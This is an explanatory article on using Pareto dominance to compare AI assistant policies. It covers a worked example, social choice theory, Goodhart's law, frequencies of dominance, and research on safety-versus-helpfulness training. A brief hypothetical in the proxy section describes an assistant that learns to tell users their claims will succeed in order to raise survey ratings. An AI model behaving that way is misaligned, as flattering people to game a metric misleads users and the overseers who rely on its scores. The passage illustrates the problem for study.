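# When Pareto dominance should guide the choice among AI policies scored on several criteria

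## The Pareto rule and what it takes as input

When options are scored on several criteria, one Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The relation is named after the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). Welfare economists use it to compare states of society, and engineers use it in multi-objective optimisation, where a designer wants to maximise or minimise several quantities at once. Choices about AI systems often involve several goals too. An assistant that refuses more requests may be safer but less useful, and a duty to keep records may help auditors but reduce users' privacy.

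A *policy* is any candidate way for an AI system to act, or for somebody to configure, deploy or regulate it. A *criterion* is one respect in which policies receive scores, coded so that a higher score is better. An error rate, for example, needs a minus sign. A refusal rate is better scored by its closeness to a target rate that somebody has to pick, because an assistant that refuses everything and an assistant that refuses nothing are both bad.

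Write sᵢ(x) for the score of policy x on criterion i, with m criteria in all. The *score vector* of x is the list (s₁(x), …, sₘ(x)). Policy x *dominates* policy y if and only if

sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) for every i from 1 to m, and sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(y) for at least one j.

Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give the same definition with the inequalities reversed, because they minimise. They also note that dominance between score vectors is a strict partial order, which means that no vector dominates itself, and that if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. Two policies therefore cannot dominate each other.

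Two policies are in *conflict* when each is better than the other on some criterion, so that neither dominates. The *non-dominated set*, or Pareto front, contains the available policies that no other available policy dominates. The *strict Pareto rule* is to prefer one policy to another if and only if the first dominates the second. The "if" and the "only if" are separate commitments. Anyone who ranks policies by a weighted sum with positive weights accepts the "if", because the sum rises when one score rises and none falls, but rejects the "only if".

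Authors attach "weak", "strict" and "strong" to different dominance conditions. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, call the condition in the formula above strict domination, while *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) calls it weak dominance. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, just say "dominates" and keep "strictly dominates" for an option that is better on every criterion, which Tu and colleagues call strong domination. Tu and colleagues define weak domination so that it holds even between two identical score vectors.

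The economist Kenneth Arrow's "Weak Pareto" condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets it out, applies only when every person strictly prefers one alternative to another. "Weak" here describes the principle, which covers fewer pairs of alternatives and so demands less. Because the term's meaning varies, it is safer to rely on the inequalities in a definition than on the word "weak" or "weakly".

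### Five policies for a public-service assistant

Suppose a public agency wants an AI assistant to answer questions about benefits, permits and taxes, and its staff have five candidate policies. Their scores, from 0 to 100, are invented.

| Policy | Safety | Usefulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 92 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| D (refuses almost everything) | 99 | 5 | 95 |
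| E | 78 | 80 | 65 |

The pairwise test compares two policies' rows column by column. If one policy is ahead in at least one column and behind in none, it dominates the other. If each is ahead in at least one column, the two conflict. With five policies, there are ten pairs to compare.

| Pair | Ahead on safety | Ahead on usefulness | Ahead on privacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | equal | B dominates A |
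| A and C | A | C | equal | conflict |
| A and D | D | A | D | conflict |
| A and E | A | E | A | conflict |
| B and C | B | C | equal | conflict |
| B and D | D | B | D | conflict |
| B and E | B | E | B | conflict |
| C and D | D | C | D | conflict |
| C and E | C | C | C | C dominates E |
| D and E | D | E | D | conflict |

To find the non-dominated set the agency does not have to run all ten tests. It can go down the list with a shortlist in hand:

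1. A goes on the shortlist, which is empty.
2. B dominates A, so B replaces it.
3. C conflicts with B and joins the shortlist.
4. D conflicts with both B and C, and joins as well.
5. E conflicts with B, but C dominates E, so E stays off.

That takes six tests, and B, C and D remain. Dropping A early is safe because dominance is transitive, so B also dominates any policy that A dominates. The search does not always reduce the number of comparisons. Emmerich and Deutz note that it takes all n(n − 1)/2 of them when all n policies conflict with one another.

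D belongs to the non-dominated set, even though it refuses almost everything, because no other policy reaches 99 on safety. It would still belong with a usefulness score of zero. Any policy that scores higher than all the others on one criterion is non-dominated, whatever its other scores are.

The non-dominated set also depends on which policies are available. If the agency's lawyers rule out C, E returns to the set, since only C dominated it. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of a buyer who compares cars on price and speed. A BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine because it is cheaper and faster. But the BMW is silver, and if the buyer won't accept a silver car, the Lincoln is among the non-dominated options.

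An option in the non-dominated set does not necessarily rank above every option outside it. *International university rankings*, which applies dominance to universities, describes sorting options into layers by finding the non-dominated set, removing it, and repeating the process on what is left. Here the first layer is B, C and D, and the second is A and E. The rule still does not put D above E, because E is 75 points more useful and D is better on another criterion.

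A looser filter would keep A as well. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) defines an option as weakly Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on every criterion. A meets this definition because B only equals it on privacy, but E does not, because C beats it on all three criteria. An agency that required only weak optimality could therefore choose A even though B is safer and more useful at the same level of privacy.

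### A winner, a tie or no verdict

For any pair of policies, the rule returns a winner if one dominates the other, a tie if their score vectors are identical, and no verdict if they conflict. Of the ten pairs in the table, two have a winner, eight conflict and none tie.

A tie and a conflict both leave the agency without a preference, but only a tie means that the two policies are equally good. If a conflict meant this too, D would be exactly as good as both A and B, because it conflicts with each of them. A and B would then have to be equally good, which is false because B dominates A.

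The same three policies show the difference in another way. B scores 2 points higher than A on safety and 5 points higher on usefulness, yet it conflicts with D just as A does. If A had been tied with D, that gain would have put B ahead of D. Any improvement to one of two tied policies breaks the tie, but a conflict persists until the improved policy is at least as good as the other on every criterion. Emmerich and Deutz therefore define the two relations separately, calling two options indifferent when each is at least as good as the other and incomparable when neither is.

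If two policies tie, the agency can toss a coin and lose nothing on any criterion it scored. But if it tosses a coin between B and D, it will give up either 60 points of usefulness or 7 points of safety and 25 of privacy.

Calling Pareto conflicts ties would require letting indifference be intransitive, a possibility examined by social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual rankings into a collective one. Arrow's theorem is that no procedure for ranking three or more alternatives satisfies a short list of mild-looking conditions, one of which is that the result be a proper ranking, with transitive indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that the other conditions can be met together if group indifference may be intransitive. Allan Gibbard then showed that every such procedure has a set of oligarchs: the group adopts any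 strict preference that they all share, and it never adopts one that goes against the strict preference of any of them. If a committee called every Pareto conflict a tie, all its members would be oligarchs, since one member's objection would be enough to block a group preference.

Gaps in an ordering are often harmless. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who must choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best, so she doesn't need to rank the other four. The agency's gaps matter because they fall between B, C and D, the policies it still has to choose from.

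### Order without a common scale

The pairwise test uses only the order of the scores within each column and never compares scores from different columns. The agency could therefore square the privacy scores, or replace the five safety scores with the ranks 1 to 5, without changing any entry in the table of pairs. This is a large part of the method's appeal in engineering, where objectives have their own scales and units, as *Multi-objective resistance-capacitance optimization algorithm* notes. Safety might be measured by the rate of harmful answers, usefulness by a user survey, and privacy by an auditor's grade.

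Unlike dominance, a ranking by total score can change when one criterion is rescaled. The plain totals are 220 for A, 227 for B, 235 for C, 199 for D and 223 for E, which puts C first and D last. If the agency scores usefulness out of 50 instead, each usefulness score halves and the totals become 190, 194.5, 192.5, 196.5 and 183. D, the assistant that refuses almost everything, now comes first, although the assistants themselves haven't changed. B still dominates A, and C still dominates E.

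The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states this point precisely for scores that measure people's welfare. If the scores carry only ordinal information, replacing each Wᵢ with φᵢ(Wᵢ), where φᵢ is any increasing function and may differ for each i, loses none of that information. These replacements never change which options dominate others, but they can change a ranking by totals. The ranking by totals stays the same if each Wᵢ is replaced with aWᵢ + bᵢ, with the same positive a for every i. The shifts bᵢ may differ because each adds the same amount to every option's total. Adding scores therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether a point of safety and a point of privacy have a common unit.

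Rounding does not count as rescaling, because it merges scores that were different. Suppose the agency reports only bands of ten points. A and B both fall in the nineties for safety, the sixties for usefulness and the seventies for privacy, so they tie and B no longer dominates A. Rounding can also create dominance. If it removes a policy's only lead over a rival, and the rival still leads on another criterion, the rival now dominates. When an agency works from letter grades or traffic-light ratings, some of its verdicts may therefore come from the grading.

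### Criteria as coordinates, people as coordinates

The coordinates in the formula can stand for different things. In the agency's table they are criteria. In welfare economics they are people, and sᵢ(x) measures how well off person i is under x. One state of society then dominates another if nobody is worse off in it and somebody is better off, and economists call moving from the second to the first a Pareto improvement. In social choice theory the coordinates are people's preferences, and the principle is one of unanimity, under which the group should prefer x to y if everyone in it does.

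The version of Pareto dominance that compares outcomes for people came first. *Multi-and many-objective optimization*, a survey of methods for drug design, dates Pareto's introduction of the idea to 1896. Emmerich and Deutz report that some writers call it Edgeworth–Pareto dominance because Francis Edgeworth had mentioned it earlier. It suited economists who doubted that anyone could compare one person's gain with another's loss, because it only requires comparing levels of welfare for the same person. In Arrow's framework, those are the only meaningful comparisons.

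Engineers and computer scientists later applied the Pareto rule to design goals, whereas economists had applied it to people. In 1975 H. T. Kung, Fabrizio Luccio and Franco Preparata published an algorithm for finding the maxima of a set of vectors, which is the general form of the agency's filtering problem.

The two uses rest on different grounds and can disagree about the same pair of policies. Neither C nor D dominates the other on criteria, but every user and every official might still prefer C, an assistant that answers questions, in which case C wins by unanimity. Conversely, B dominates A on criteria, but people may not unanimously prefer it. They would if each person received exactly the scores in the table and cared only about having more of each. But a usefulness of 65 is an average over users, and some group of them may find B less useful than A. The claim that B Pareto-dominates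 A is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether the coordinates are criteria or people.

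## When dominance is a sufficient reason to choose

If the agency's three criteria cover everything that matters about the assistant, and a higher score on each is always better, the agency should choose B over A. It doesn't first have to decide how much usefulness or privacy it would give up for more safety.

We can see why by changing A's scores into B's one at a time. Raising safety takes (90, 60, 70) to (92, 60, 70), which is an improvement because nothing else has changed. Raising usefulness is another improvement and gives B's scores, (92, 65, 70). The same reasoning applies to any function V that gives each score vector an overall value and rises whenever one score rises and the others stay fixed. If x dominates y, we can get from y's vector to x's by raising at least one score and lowering none, so V(x) > V(y). No actual policy needs to have the intermediate scores (92, 60, 70), as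 long as the agency can say that they would be better than A's.

This argument covers weighted sums with positive weights, products of positive scores, and any other formula that rewards each criterion. Two officials who disagree about the weights will still both rank B above A. When policies conflict, the officials may rank them differently, because a large enough weight on any criterion where y is ahead of x gives y the higher sum. So x dominates y exactly when every weighted sum with positive weights ranks x higher.

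Some methods reward a higher score on a criterion only in some cases. An official who judges each policy by its lowest score gives A 60 and B 65. If B had only matched A on usefulness, she would have rated both 60, even though B scored higher on safety. Her method can fail to reward an improvement, but it never ranks a dominated policy above the one that dominates it.

### An inequality index that favours the worse outcome

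Other methods do get the order wrong. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers whose control systems share out resources such as road space or grid capacity, gives an example with two agents. Each coordinate is one person's cost, so lower is better. The costs are (1, 2) under one outcome and (3, 3) under the other, so both agents are better off with (1, 2).

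The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, points the other way. For n costs J₁, …, Jₙ with mean J̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢ − Jⱼ| / (2n²J̄).

For (1, 2), the differences add up to 2 because the sum counts the pair in both directions, so G = 2/(2 × 4 × 1.5) = 1/6. For (3, 3), G = 0. A designer who minimises the index will therefore choose (3, 3), which leaves both agents worse off. According to Hall and colleagues, three other inequality measures (the Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation) lead to the same choice.

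The index fails the condition on V because it can get worse when an agent's cost falls. If the first agent's cost drops from 3 to 1 while the second's stays at 3, G rises from 0 to 1/4. One formula in the tutorial counts inequality without this defect by multiplying the average cost by 1 + γG, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The adjusted cost of (1, 2) is then 1.5 + 0.25γ, at most 1.75, while that of (3, 3) is 3. This settles which outcome to choose only if equality has no value apart from its effects on people, a question for a later section.

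Another of the tutorial's examples shows that the period over which costs are added up also matters. A controller assigns a task twice. Each time, it can give the whole task to one agent, at a cost of 10 to that agent and none to the other, or split it, at a cost of 8 to each. A controller that minimises the largest cost in each round will split the task both times, so each agent bears a total cost of 16. If the agents took turns doing the whole task, each would bear a total of 10. Taking turns therefore dominates splitting on total costs, but neither dominates the other if each agent's cost in each round is a separate coordinate.

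### Missing criteria

Suppose the agency forgot to score accessibility for people who use screen readers, and that A would score 80 and B 40. With this fourth criterion included, neither policy dominates the other, and A leads by 300 to 267 under equal weights. If the agency has already replaced A with B based on the other three criteria, it may have made its service worse.

Adding a criterion can turn B's dominance over A into a conflict, but it can't make A dominate B, because B is still ahead on safety and usefulness. The list of criteria doesn't have to be complete, but it has to include every criterion on which A is better. The agency can leave out any criterion on which the two policies are equal, and it can leave out running costs if B is cheaper.

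One way to look for an advantage that the criteria miss is to ask why anybody proposed the dominated policy, A, or kept it. If A has been in use for years while a policy that beats it was available, A may be cheap, or the staff may know its faults and how to work around them. Inertia could also explain A's long use, so it is a reason to recheck the list of criteria but not a reason to choose A.

### Criteria that are good only up to a point

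Suppose the agency measures thoroughness by the number of relevant facts in an answer. Policy P gives 6, policy Q gives 30, and the policies are equal on every other criterion, so Q dominates P. But under Q, a claimant who wants to know a deadline must find it among 30 facts. If the ideal number is 8 and the agency scores closeness to it, P misses by 2 and Q by 22, so P dominates Q. Treating more as better when it isn't can therefore reverse which policy dominates.

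Recoding works if there is a single ideal. If a first-time claimant is best served by 5 facts and a tax adviser by 20, P may come closer to the ideal for the claimant and Q for the adviser. The agency then needs a separate criterion for each group, and neither P nor Q dominates the other.

On some criteria, a higher score stops helping above a certain level. In a video-streaming example from Hall and colleagues, the picture runs at 30 frames per second once the data rate is high enough. A policy that supplies more data than this scores higher on data rate but is no better for the viewer. If the extra data costs money and the table has no column for cost, the dominating policy is the worse choice.

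### Criteria that interact

A criterion is *preferentially independent* of the others if we would rank its levels in the same order whatever the other scores are. The step-by-step argument relies on this because it treats every increase in a single score as an improvement, regardless of the other scores.

Dominance on accuracy and confidence can be an insufficient reason to choose a policy. Suppose people are more likely to act on an answer that sounds confident, and that a person gains 3 points by acting on a correct answer and loses 7 by acting on a wrong one. Assistant R is right 60% of the time, and 40% of its users act on its answers. Assistant S is right 62% of the time and sounds more confident, so 90% of its users act. S is ahead on both criteria, but it does more harm. Users who act on R's advice lose 1 point each on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7), and those who act on S's lose 0.8,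 so the total loss per hundred users is 40 points with R and 72 with S. With these gains and losses, sounding more confident helps users only when accuracy is above 70%.

Averages cause a different kind of trouble, even if more of each criterion is always better. A commenter on Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone who needs both food and water. With f units of food and w of water, up to 1,000 of each, this person survives for

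0.001f + 0.001w + min(f, w) days.

One policy supplies 100 units each of food and water and keeps the person alive for 100.2 days. The other tosses a coin and supplies either 1,000 units of food and no water, or 1,000 units of water and no food. It dominates on both averages, with 500 units of each, but the person dies after a day either way.

Even without randomizing, an AI assistant can dominate another on average scores when none of its own answers is both accurate and clear. If half its answers are accurate but unreadable and the other half are readable but wrong, it may average 50 on both accuracy and clarity. It then dominates an assistant that scores 40 on both in every answer.

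The remedy is to score the combination. Another commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gives the example of a person who values her own happiness, x, and everyone else's, y, but finds either nearly worthless without the other. He replaces the two criteria with min(x, 10y) and min(y, 10x). On the old criteria, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5) and dominates a guaranteed (2, 2). On the new criteria, the coin toss scores (0, 0), and the guaranteed (2, 2) dominates it. For the assistant, the agency could count the answers that are both accurate and clear.

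### Scores that stand in for something else

The agency can't observe usefulness directly, so it relies on a user survey. To establish dominance, the survey only has to rank the policies correctly, though other respondents might rank them differently. Comparing totals requires more than the correct order. Hall and colleagues call a proxy consistent if it ranks outcomes in the same order as people's true costs do. For weighted sums, consistency again requires a common unit but not a common zero.

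Their example is a grid operator that has to cut back the power households generate. It doesn't know what each household loses, so it assumes a fixed cost per unit. The real cost per unit varies, because households use some of the power in place of expensive electricity from the grid and sell the rest to the grid for less. The operator may get the totals wrong, but as long as every household prefers a smaller cut to a larger one, it can still tell whether one plan dominates another.

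Optimising for a proxy can make even its ranking wrong. Suppose three assistants score 60, 65 and 70 in the survey and resolve 50%, 55% and 60% of cases, so the survey ranks them correctly. A developer then trains a fourth assistant to get high survey ratings, and it learns to tell people that their claims will probably succeed. It scores 90 in the survey but resolves 45% of cases. If all four score equally on the other criteria, the fourth assistant dominates the rest even though it is the least useful.

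This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Even without training, if the agency picks the top scorer from several hundred variants, it will tend to get one whose score overstates its usefulness. Hall and colleagues point out that nobody can misreport a measured proxy, but a system can still learn to raise the measurement itself. A better safeguard is to check whether the lead holds on a second measure, such as an audit of closed cases, that nobody has used for training or selection. A later section covers random error in the scores, which is a separate problem.

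### Rights and procedures

A version of B could read applicants' tax records without asking them. It would score 5 points higher than B on usefulness and, because the auditors count only leaks, the same on privacy. It would therefore dominate B, but if applicants have a legal right to refuse, the agency must not choose it, however much more useful it is.

Adding a column for consent would not capture the right, which rules out the new version altogether. With that column, each version would score higher than the other on some criterion, so the strict Pareto rule would not rank them. The agency has to remove the new version from the list before comparing scores.

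How an agency adopts a policy can matter too. Two identical assistants have identical scores, even if the agency adopted one after the legally required consultation and the other in secret. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that people's acceptance of an allocation depends on how it was decided as well as on who gets what.

Their own central theorem excludes such facts unless they affect people's costs. It assumes that an outcome ranks higher if it costs everyone less, that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's costs under those two, and that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. A single function of the costs then determines the whole ranking. Anyone who thinks a right matters apart from costs must reject one of these assumptions.

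### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that the assumption to question is the Pareto principle itself. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that it can clash with even a very small amount of personal liberty. His result concerns people's preferences and combines three conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
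- At least two people are each *decisive* over some pair of options, which means that society must rank that pair as they do.
- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.

Decisiveness is meant for personal matters, such as whether to have pink or white walls. The unanimity condition is the weak version used in Arrow's theorem.

Sen's best-known example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would rather Prude had to read it.

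| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads a book is his own affair, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's own affair, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by unanimity society must also rank "Prude" above "Lewd". These rankings form a cycle, with "nobody" above "Prude", "Prude" above "Lewd", and "Lewd" above "nobody", so whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

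The proof extends beyond the book example. Let one person be decisive over x and y, and another over z and w. Because the procedure must handle all rankings, we may suppose that the first person's order is w, x, y, z and the second's is y, z, w, x. The first person's choice puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so dominance puts y above z and w above x. Together these rankings form a cycle, with x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. If the two pairs share one option, the book example supplies the cycle. If they are the same pair, the two people need only disagree about it. Dominance is transitive, so it cannot produce a cycle by itself, but it can when combined with rankings that come from rights.

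Sen's critics Hillinger and Lapham accepted the proof but not his idea of liberalism. They argued that there is no presumption in favour of free choice when a choice affects other people's welfare, and what Lewd reads makes Prude unhappy. Sen (1971) replied, in a paper also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that this version of liberalism protects an action only as long as nobody objects to it. It therefore requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle and adds no protection for privacy or minority rights. This seems a strong answer, since people rarely need a right to do something that nobody objects to.

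Allan Gibbard proposed a second solution in 1974, which is to let people waive their rights. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore has a reason to waive his right and read it himself, which both men prefer. But somebody would have to make sure that Prude reads the book as agreed, and a society that checks what people read in private has already lost much of the liberty in question.

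One can also limit the Pareto principle so that unanimity no longer settles every question. Under one proposal, preferences about other people's private affairs don't count, which removes the unanimous preference for "Prude" over "Lewd". Another, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, applies the principle to the choice of a code of rights and to what individuals choose within the code, but not to each outcome separately.

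The website Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even when the theory allows people to describe the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing this would ease the conflict.

The agency could run into Sen's problem if it let each applicant choose between the assistant and a human caseworker and applicants had strong views about one another's choices. Everyone might then prefer an arrangement that overrides those choices, but that shared preference alone would not show that the agency should adopt it.

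### Non-dominated does not mean good

A policy on the Pareto front isn't necessarily better than one off it, though people sometimes read the front that way. With equal weights, E totals 223 and D totals 199, even though D is on the agency's front and E is not.

D scores 21 points higher than E on safety and 30 points higher on privacy, but 75 points lower on usefulness. If safety and privacy have equal weight, each must count about one and a half times as much as usefulness for D to come out ahead. An agency that gives usefulness more relative weight than that and moves from E to D "because D is Pareto-optimal" makes its service worse by its own standards.

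The misreading starts from a true statement, which is that each dominated policy in a finite set is dominated by at least one non-dominated policy. We can find one by replacing the dominated policy with a policy that dominates it, and repeating until we reach a policy that nothing dominates. Because dominance is transitive, this search never returns to an earlier policy, so it must end. Starting from E, it ends at C. The agency therefore loses nothing by restricting its choice to the front, provided that it then chooses well. If it drew B, C or D at random, it would have a one-in-three chance of replacing E with D.

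*A fungibility theorem* proves that if a decision-maker can also choose among policies by lottery, every non-dominated policy has the highest weighted sum of scores for some set of non-negative weights. D, for example, has the highest sum when safety gets all the weight. But the theorem gives little reason to choose D, because it does not specify which weights to use, as its author accepts, and hardly anyone would give usefulness no weight.

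### A checklist

The agency should replace a policy with one that dominates it if all the conditions below hold. If any condition fails, the agency should correct the table or the list of eligible policies and compare again.

1. The agency has stated whether the coordinates are criteria or people, and what period the scores cover.
2. Nothing that the table leaves out favours the dominated policy.
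3. On each criterion, a higher score is better throughout the range in which the two policies differ.
4. A higher score remains better whatever the other scores are, and no average conceals a bad combination.
5. Each score puts the two policies in the same order as the thing it stands for, even if somebody has trained or selected policies on that score.
6. The dominating policy is available and violates no right, law or required procedure.
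7. Measurement error is unlikely to account for the verdict.
8. The replacement is the policy that dominates the old one, and not merely some other member of the non-dominated set.

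## How often one AI policy dominates another

The checklist helps only if some policy dominates another. How often that happens depends on how many criteria the agency scores and on whether policies that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others.

Take two policies with random scores on d criteria. The scores are independent of one another and never tie. The first policy is ahead on any one criterion with probability 1/2, so it is ahead on all of them with probability (1/2)^d. The second has the same chance, so the probability that one of the two dominates the other is

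2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

| Criteria | Chance that one of two policies dominates the other | Expected non-dominated policies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |

The last column's value for two criteria comes from ranking the 100 policies from best to worst on the first criterion. The policy in place k is non-dominated only if it beats the k − 1 policies ahead of it on the second criterion, and the chance of that is 1/k. The expected size of the front is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. With three criteria, the policy in place k has to be non-dominated among the first k on the other two. The chance of that is H(k)/k, where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and these chances add up to about 14.3. The same step works for each further criterion.

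With five criteria, one policy dominates the other in only one pair in sixteen. Yet the rule removes more than half of the policies, because it compares each one with 99 others and removes it if any of them dominates it. With ten criteria, dominance is so much rarer that the rule removes only about six policies in a hundred.

The results for the agency's five assistants are close to what chance would produce. One assistant dominated the other in two of the ten pairs (20%), compared with an expected 25%, and three of the five were non-dominated, compared with an expected 3.3. Dominance may be rarer than chance would predict in a developer's shortlist, because the developer has probably discarded any version that another one beat on every criterion. If the developer made those cuts using the agency's own criteria and scores, no policy on the shortlist will dominate another.

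### Correlated criteria

In practice, criteria are seldom independent. A more capable model may give answers that are both more accurate and clearer, which makes dominance more common. Dominance becomes rarer if a longer refusal list makes an assistant safer but less useful.

Suppose each policy's score on a criterion is the sum of a common part, such as the capability of the underlying model, and a part specific to that criterion. If all these parts are independent and vary equally, scores on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that one of two policies dominates the other is 2/(d + 1), where d is the number of criteria. That is 67% for two criteria, 50% for three, 33% for five and 18% for ten. For ten criteria, the chance is about ninety times what it would be without the common part.

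For two criteria with normally distributed scores and correlation ρ, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Suppose policies are scored on two criteria, and the scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The chance that one of two randomly drawn policies dominates the other is 86% for ρ = 0.9, 33% for ρ = −0.5 and 14% for ρ = −0.9. In the extreme case, where policies divide a fixed budget among the criteria and their scores always add up to the same total, no policy can dominate another, however few criteria there are.

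One policy can therefore dominate another even when there are many criteria. If ten criteria measure roughly the same quality, a policy that scores higher on one will often score higher on all of them. But even with only two criteria, usually neither policy will dominate if higher scores on one tend to come with lower scores on the other.

### Who chooses the criteria

Adding a criterion can turn dominance into a conflict, so whoever chooses the criteria has some influence over the result. For example, if A's vendor knows that B dominates A but that A's answers follow the wording of official forms more closely, it might persuade the agency to score that too.

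Even without inside knowledge, the vendor has a good chance of finding a new criterion that stops A from being dominated. If one policy dominates A, a new independent criterion does this half the time. If the vendor can try five such criteria and propose whichever one works, the chance rises to 97%. If k policies dominate A, the chance that a single new criterion works is 1/(k + 1), because A has to beat all of them on it.

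Splitting an existing criterion can have the same effect. B's usefulness score of 65 might be the average of 75 on benefits, 70 on permits and 50 on taxes, while A scores 60 on each. If the three topics are separate criteria, A leads on taxes, so B no longer dominates it. Here the split may well be justified, since A serves people with tax questions better and the average doesn't show this.

Leaving out a criterion has a stronger effect, because it can eliminate a competing policy altogether. If the agency drops safety, C dominates A, B and E. If it drops usefulness instead, D, the assistant that refuses almost everything, leads on both remaining criteria and so dominates all the others.

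The checklist includes checking whether the table omits any criterion that favours the dominated policy, and a vendor selling that policy will always have one to suggest. Some omissions are real, so the agency can't refuse every addition, but it can settle the list of criteria before anyone sees the scores. If someone proposes a criterion later, the agency can ask whether it would have seemed worth including had it counted against the dominated policy. It can also publish the results with and without the new criterion, so that readers know when a policy avoids being dominated only because of one late addition.

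### When every policy is Pareto optimal

Anyone could keep any policy from being dominated by adding "similarity to this policy" as a criterion. That would be absurd on an agency's scoresheet, but a theorem in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a very broad set of test situations has a similar effect without anyone intending it.

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A policy specifies an action for every possible history. An environment determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. Each environment is a criterion, and a policy's score on it is its expected total reward there, with later rewards discounted. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI, his theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is Pareto optimal, or non-dominated,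 over these environments. The 2015 theorem is that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments includes all the computable ones.

The proof supposes that some policy, call it the challenger, dominates another, the incumbent, and derives a contradiction:

1. The challenger does better in at least one environment, so the two policies must at some point act differently after the same history.
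2. Construct a new environment that first reproduces this history, whatever the agent does.
3. If the agent then takes the incumbent's action, the environment pays the maximum reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it takes any other action, the reward is 0 forever.
4. The incumbent does better than the challenger in this environment, so the challenger doesn't dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments", because they reward one policy and punish its rivals. Every policy has a buddy environment against each possible rival. These environments are also simple, because a program for one needs only a finite history and a single action. Such a program exists even when no program could compute the whole favored policy. Excluding more complicated environments therefore doesn't avoid the result.

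An agent that always does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal over all computable environments, and so is one that always takes the worst available action in the environment it is actually in. Pareto optimality over a set this broad is no evidence that a policy is good. A developer also can't reasonably promise that a new assistant will be at least as good as the old one in every conceivable situation, because if the two ever behave differently, the old behaviour will be better in some conceivable situation.

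Anyone who gets past the theorem by giving buddy environments little weight, on the grounds that they are contrived, has to defend the choice of weights. One option is to favour environments that short programs can produce, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, or in the paper's terms on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of machine brings its weighted score as close as we like to the best possible. Under another choice, AIXI scores close to the worst possible.

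The theorem doesn't apply to comparisons on a short list of criteria, so B still dominates A on safety, usefulness and privacy. Finding out how often dominance occurs among real AI systems on real criteria requires experiments.

### Training agents for safety and helpfulness

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) measured how training changes the safety and helpfulness of language models. The models acted as agents, using tools over several steps rather than just answering a question. They worked on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

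Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug Metformin but doesn't say by how much. An agent that guesses a dose and enters it in the patient's record is helpful but unsafe.

ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness asked, in effect, whether the agent had completed the task safely. The two scores would then have been correlated by definition, so Plaut removed the references to safety. Among the agent transcripts he used as training data, the scores were then almost unrelated, with an R² of 0.01. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to another accounts for.)

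To get these transcripts, Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks. He paired transcripts of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points and used the pairs to train four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a model more likely to produce the better-scoring transcript in a pair and less likely to produce the other. He trained each model in five ways: on safety, on helpfulness, on safety then helpfulness, on helpfulness then safety, and on the average of the two. He used half the tasks for training and half for testing, in three random splits. The model that scored the tests was always different from the one whose scores had guided the training.

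All four models were unsafe at the start because they typically acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. Safety training made them much safer but less helpful. When helpfulness training followed, the models kept 84% of the gain in safety, measured against models trained on helpfulness alone. In the opposite order, safety training removed nearly all the gain in helpfulness.

Plaut then compared each trained model's change in safety with its change in helpfulness since the start. Across all kinds of training, the changes fell close to a downward-sloping line, with an R² of 0.77. He found no clear Pareto improvement. Even training on both scores together produced a point on the same line.

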